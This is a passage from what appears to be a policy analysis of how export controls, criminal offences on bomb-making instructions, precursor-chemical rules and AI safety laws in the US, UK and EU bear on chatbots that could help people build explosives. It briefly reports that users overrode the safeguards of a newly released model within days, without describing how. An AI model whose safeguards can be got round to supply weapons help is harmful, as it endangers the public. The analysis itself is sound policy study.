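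Export controls can also slow safety testing. Sharing controlled information with a foreigner inside the United States counts as a "deemed export" to that person's country. Lawfare reports that approval for foreign biosecurity experts to see such information can take a month or more, while competition pushes AI companies to finish their tests sooner. A British bomb-disposal expert or a French rocket engineer might face the same delay before testing an unreleased American model.

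### Offences of teaching and possessing instructions

Criminal law deals with bomb-making instructions more directly. In 1999, two years after the Justice Department's report on the subject, Congress made it a crime to teach someone to make or use an explosive, or to distribute such information, if the offender intends it to further a federal crime of violence or knows that the recipient plans to use it for one. The maximum sentence is 20 years. A US soldier received a 30-month sentence in 2020 after distributing bomb-making instructions over social media.

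Prosecutors must prove intent or knowledge, which protects chemistry teachers and textbook publishers and would usually protect an AI company too. A company that trains a model on chemistry does not intend a bombing, and it rarely knows what a particular user is planning. The model's processing probably does not count as the company's knowledge, because courts look for knowledge in people, and in companies through their staff. Prosecutors would have a stronger case if an employee read a conversation about a planned attack and the company let the chatbot keep helping. There seems to have been no such prosecution.

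Victims might try to sue instead. In 1997, a federal appeals court let relatives of murder victims sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers, despite the First Amendment. But the publisher had conceded, for the sake of argument, that it meant to help criminals. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court ruled that social media companies had not aided an Islamic State attack merely by failing to keep the group off their services. An AI company could rely on that ruling, though a victim could answer that a chatbot writes the instructions itself rather than carrying other people's posts, as Twitter did.

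British law is broader, in that section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000 makes it an offence to record, possess or view online information likely to be useful to a terrorist, unless the person has a reasonable excuse such as journalism or academic research. Prosecutors do not have to prove that the person planned anything. The courts have limited the offence to information that by its nature gives practical help to terrorists, so a railway timetable does not count, even if it could help someone plan a bombing.

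A British user who got bomb-making instructions from a chatbot and saved them could therefore commit an offence without planning an attack. It is less clear whether downloading a model with its safeguards removed would be enough. The model could generate the instructions when prompted, but its weights are billions of numbers nobody can read as a document. A court would have to decide whether the weights are a record of the information.

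Section 54 of the same Act bans instruction in making explosives, with a defence for anyone whose purpose was unrelated to terrorism. That defence should cover an ordinary developer. The Terrorism Act 2006 also bans the reckless distribution of terrorist publications, and a prosecutor might try that charge against a company that had ignored repeated warnings. Jonathan Hall, the reviewer of terrorism laws, has pointed out how hard it is to identify a person legally responsible for what a chatbot generates.

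These offences let the police intervene while a plotter is still gathering information. British prosecutors regularly secure convictions under section 58, but it is harder to say how many attacks it prevents, because some of those convicted had collected manuals out of curiosity or sympathy and might never have done anything more. The American offence catches fewer harmless people, but the police must often wait until someone reveals a violent purpose.

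### Controls on precursors

Controls on materials apply whether someone learned to make explosives from a chatbot, a manual or an accomplice. An EU regulation that has applied since February 2021 bars shops from selling certain explosives precursors to the public above set concentrations, although national governments may license some buyers. Sellers must report suspicious transactions within 24 hours, and online marketplaces also have duties. These rules make it harder to get the materials and to avoid detection.

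In the earlier hypothetical four-stage plot, better information from a chatbot raised the chance of success from 0.010 to 0.018. If precursor controls halved the chance of getting the materials, from 0.2 to 0.1, the chance of success would fall to 0.009. The controls would more than cancel the chatbot's contribution, even if nobody knew the plotter had used one.

There is little direct evidence of how well the controls on chemicals work. In the preamble to the regulation, EU lawmakers credited the 2013 rules with reducing the threat but said the controls needed strengthening. This was their own judgement, unsupported by a count of prevented attacks. Controls work only for chemicals that have few everyday uses or that sellers can replace with weaker versions, and a patient plotter may still find a seller who ignores the rules.

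The United States relies much more on voluntary reporting by shops. In 2007, Congress ordered the Department of Homeland Security to write rules for sales of one widely used precursor, but the department never finished them. From the same year, the department's Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards required about 3,200 high-risk sites to protect their stocks against theft and attack. Inspectors visited the sites, and the department checked the names of people with access against a terrorist watch list. Congress let the programme's authority expire in July 2023 and had not restored it by late 2025.

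Since the lapse, the government has been able to advise these sites but not to inspect them or make them improve their security. Officials said the name checks identified more than ten people with possible terrorist links over the life of the programme. That is a small number for so many sites, though it excludes anyone the checks deterred from applying for a job. The programme was aimed at industrial sites, so it would not have stopped someone from buying small amounts in a shop.

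### Laws and tests aimed at AI

Most AI laws follow the companies' own frameworks and concentrate on mass-casualty weapons and hacking.

| Measure | What it does | Does it cover explosives or rockets? |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order, June 2026 | Invites developers to submit advanced models for government review before release | Not specifically; the focus is hacking |
| EU code of practice, 2025 | Commits signatories to assess and reduce severe risks from their most capable models | Not by name; it lists CBRN weapons |
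| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Makes large developers publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents | Rarely; it lists CBRN weapons |
| Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act, a House bill | Would make Homeland Security assess terrorist use of AI every year | Potentially, as part of the general threat |

The executive order allows up to 30 days for the review and does not require participation. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already tested models before release under agreements with the major companies, according to Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent*. HSF Kramer questions how voluntary the new arrangement is, because the government imposed export controls on Anthropic ten days after the order.

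Anthropic gave officials a preview of Fable before releasing it and worked with them to reduce the risks. Reports that users could override its safeguards still appeared within days. A review before release can find some weaknesses in time for a company to fix them, but this one did not find or fix them all. Nobody has published a comparable government test of how much a model would help with explosives or rockets.

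The EU code names four risks: CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and harmful manipulation of people. Signatories must also look for other large-scale risks to public safety. A company could decide that these include help with home-made bombs, but the emphasis on large-scale harm makes it easy to exclude them. The European Commission's power to enforce the underlying law was due to begin in August 2026, which is too recent to have produced much evidence.

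California's definition of a catastrophic risk requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or at least a billion dollars of damage, from one incident. The Oklahoma City bombing would have met that threshold, but the law counts only certain causes, such as expert-level help with CBRN weapons, serious crimes an AI commits without meaningful human oversight, and loss of control. Using a chatbot's advice to build a very large conventional bomb would fit none of these. The law also excludes information that the public can already get in much the same form elsewhere, which would exclude a lot of explosives chemistry. New York passed a similar law in December 2025.

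These laws act on the information stage by pushing companies to improve their safeguards. They would affect bomb-making indirectly. A company that builds better monitoring for biological weapons might use the same system to detect bomb plots, but none of the laws requires it to.

Congress is still gathering facts. August Pfluger, the Texas Republican who sponsored the House bill, also signed the House Homeland Security Committee's March 2026 letter to the GAO. The committee asked, among other things, how terrorist use of AI has changed the work of police and intelligence agencies, and how those agencies cooperate with technology companies to detect it. The GAO's covert tests prompted Senator Hassan to plan hearings for after she takes over the Senate committee in January 2027. Senators could ask company and FBI witnesses how many of the companies' referrals to the police led to an arrest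 or stopped an attack.
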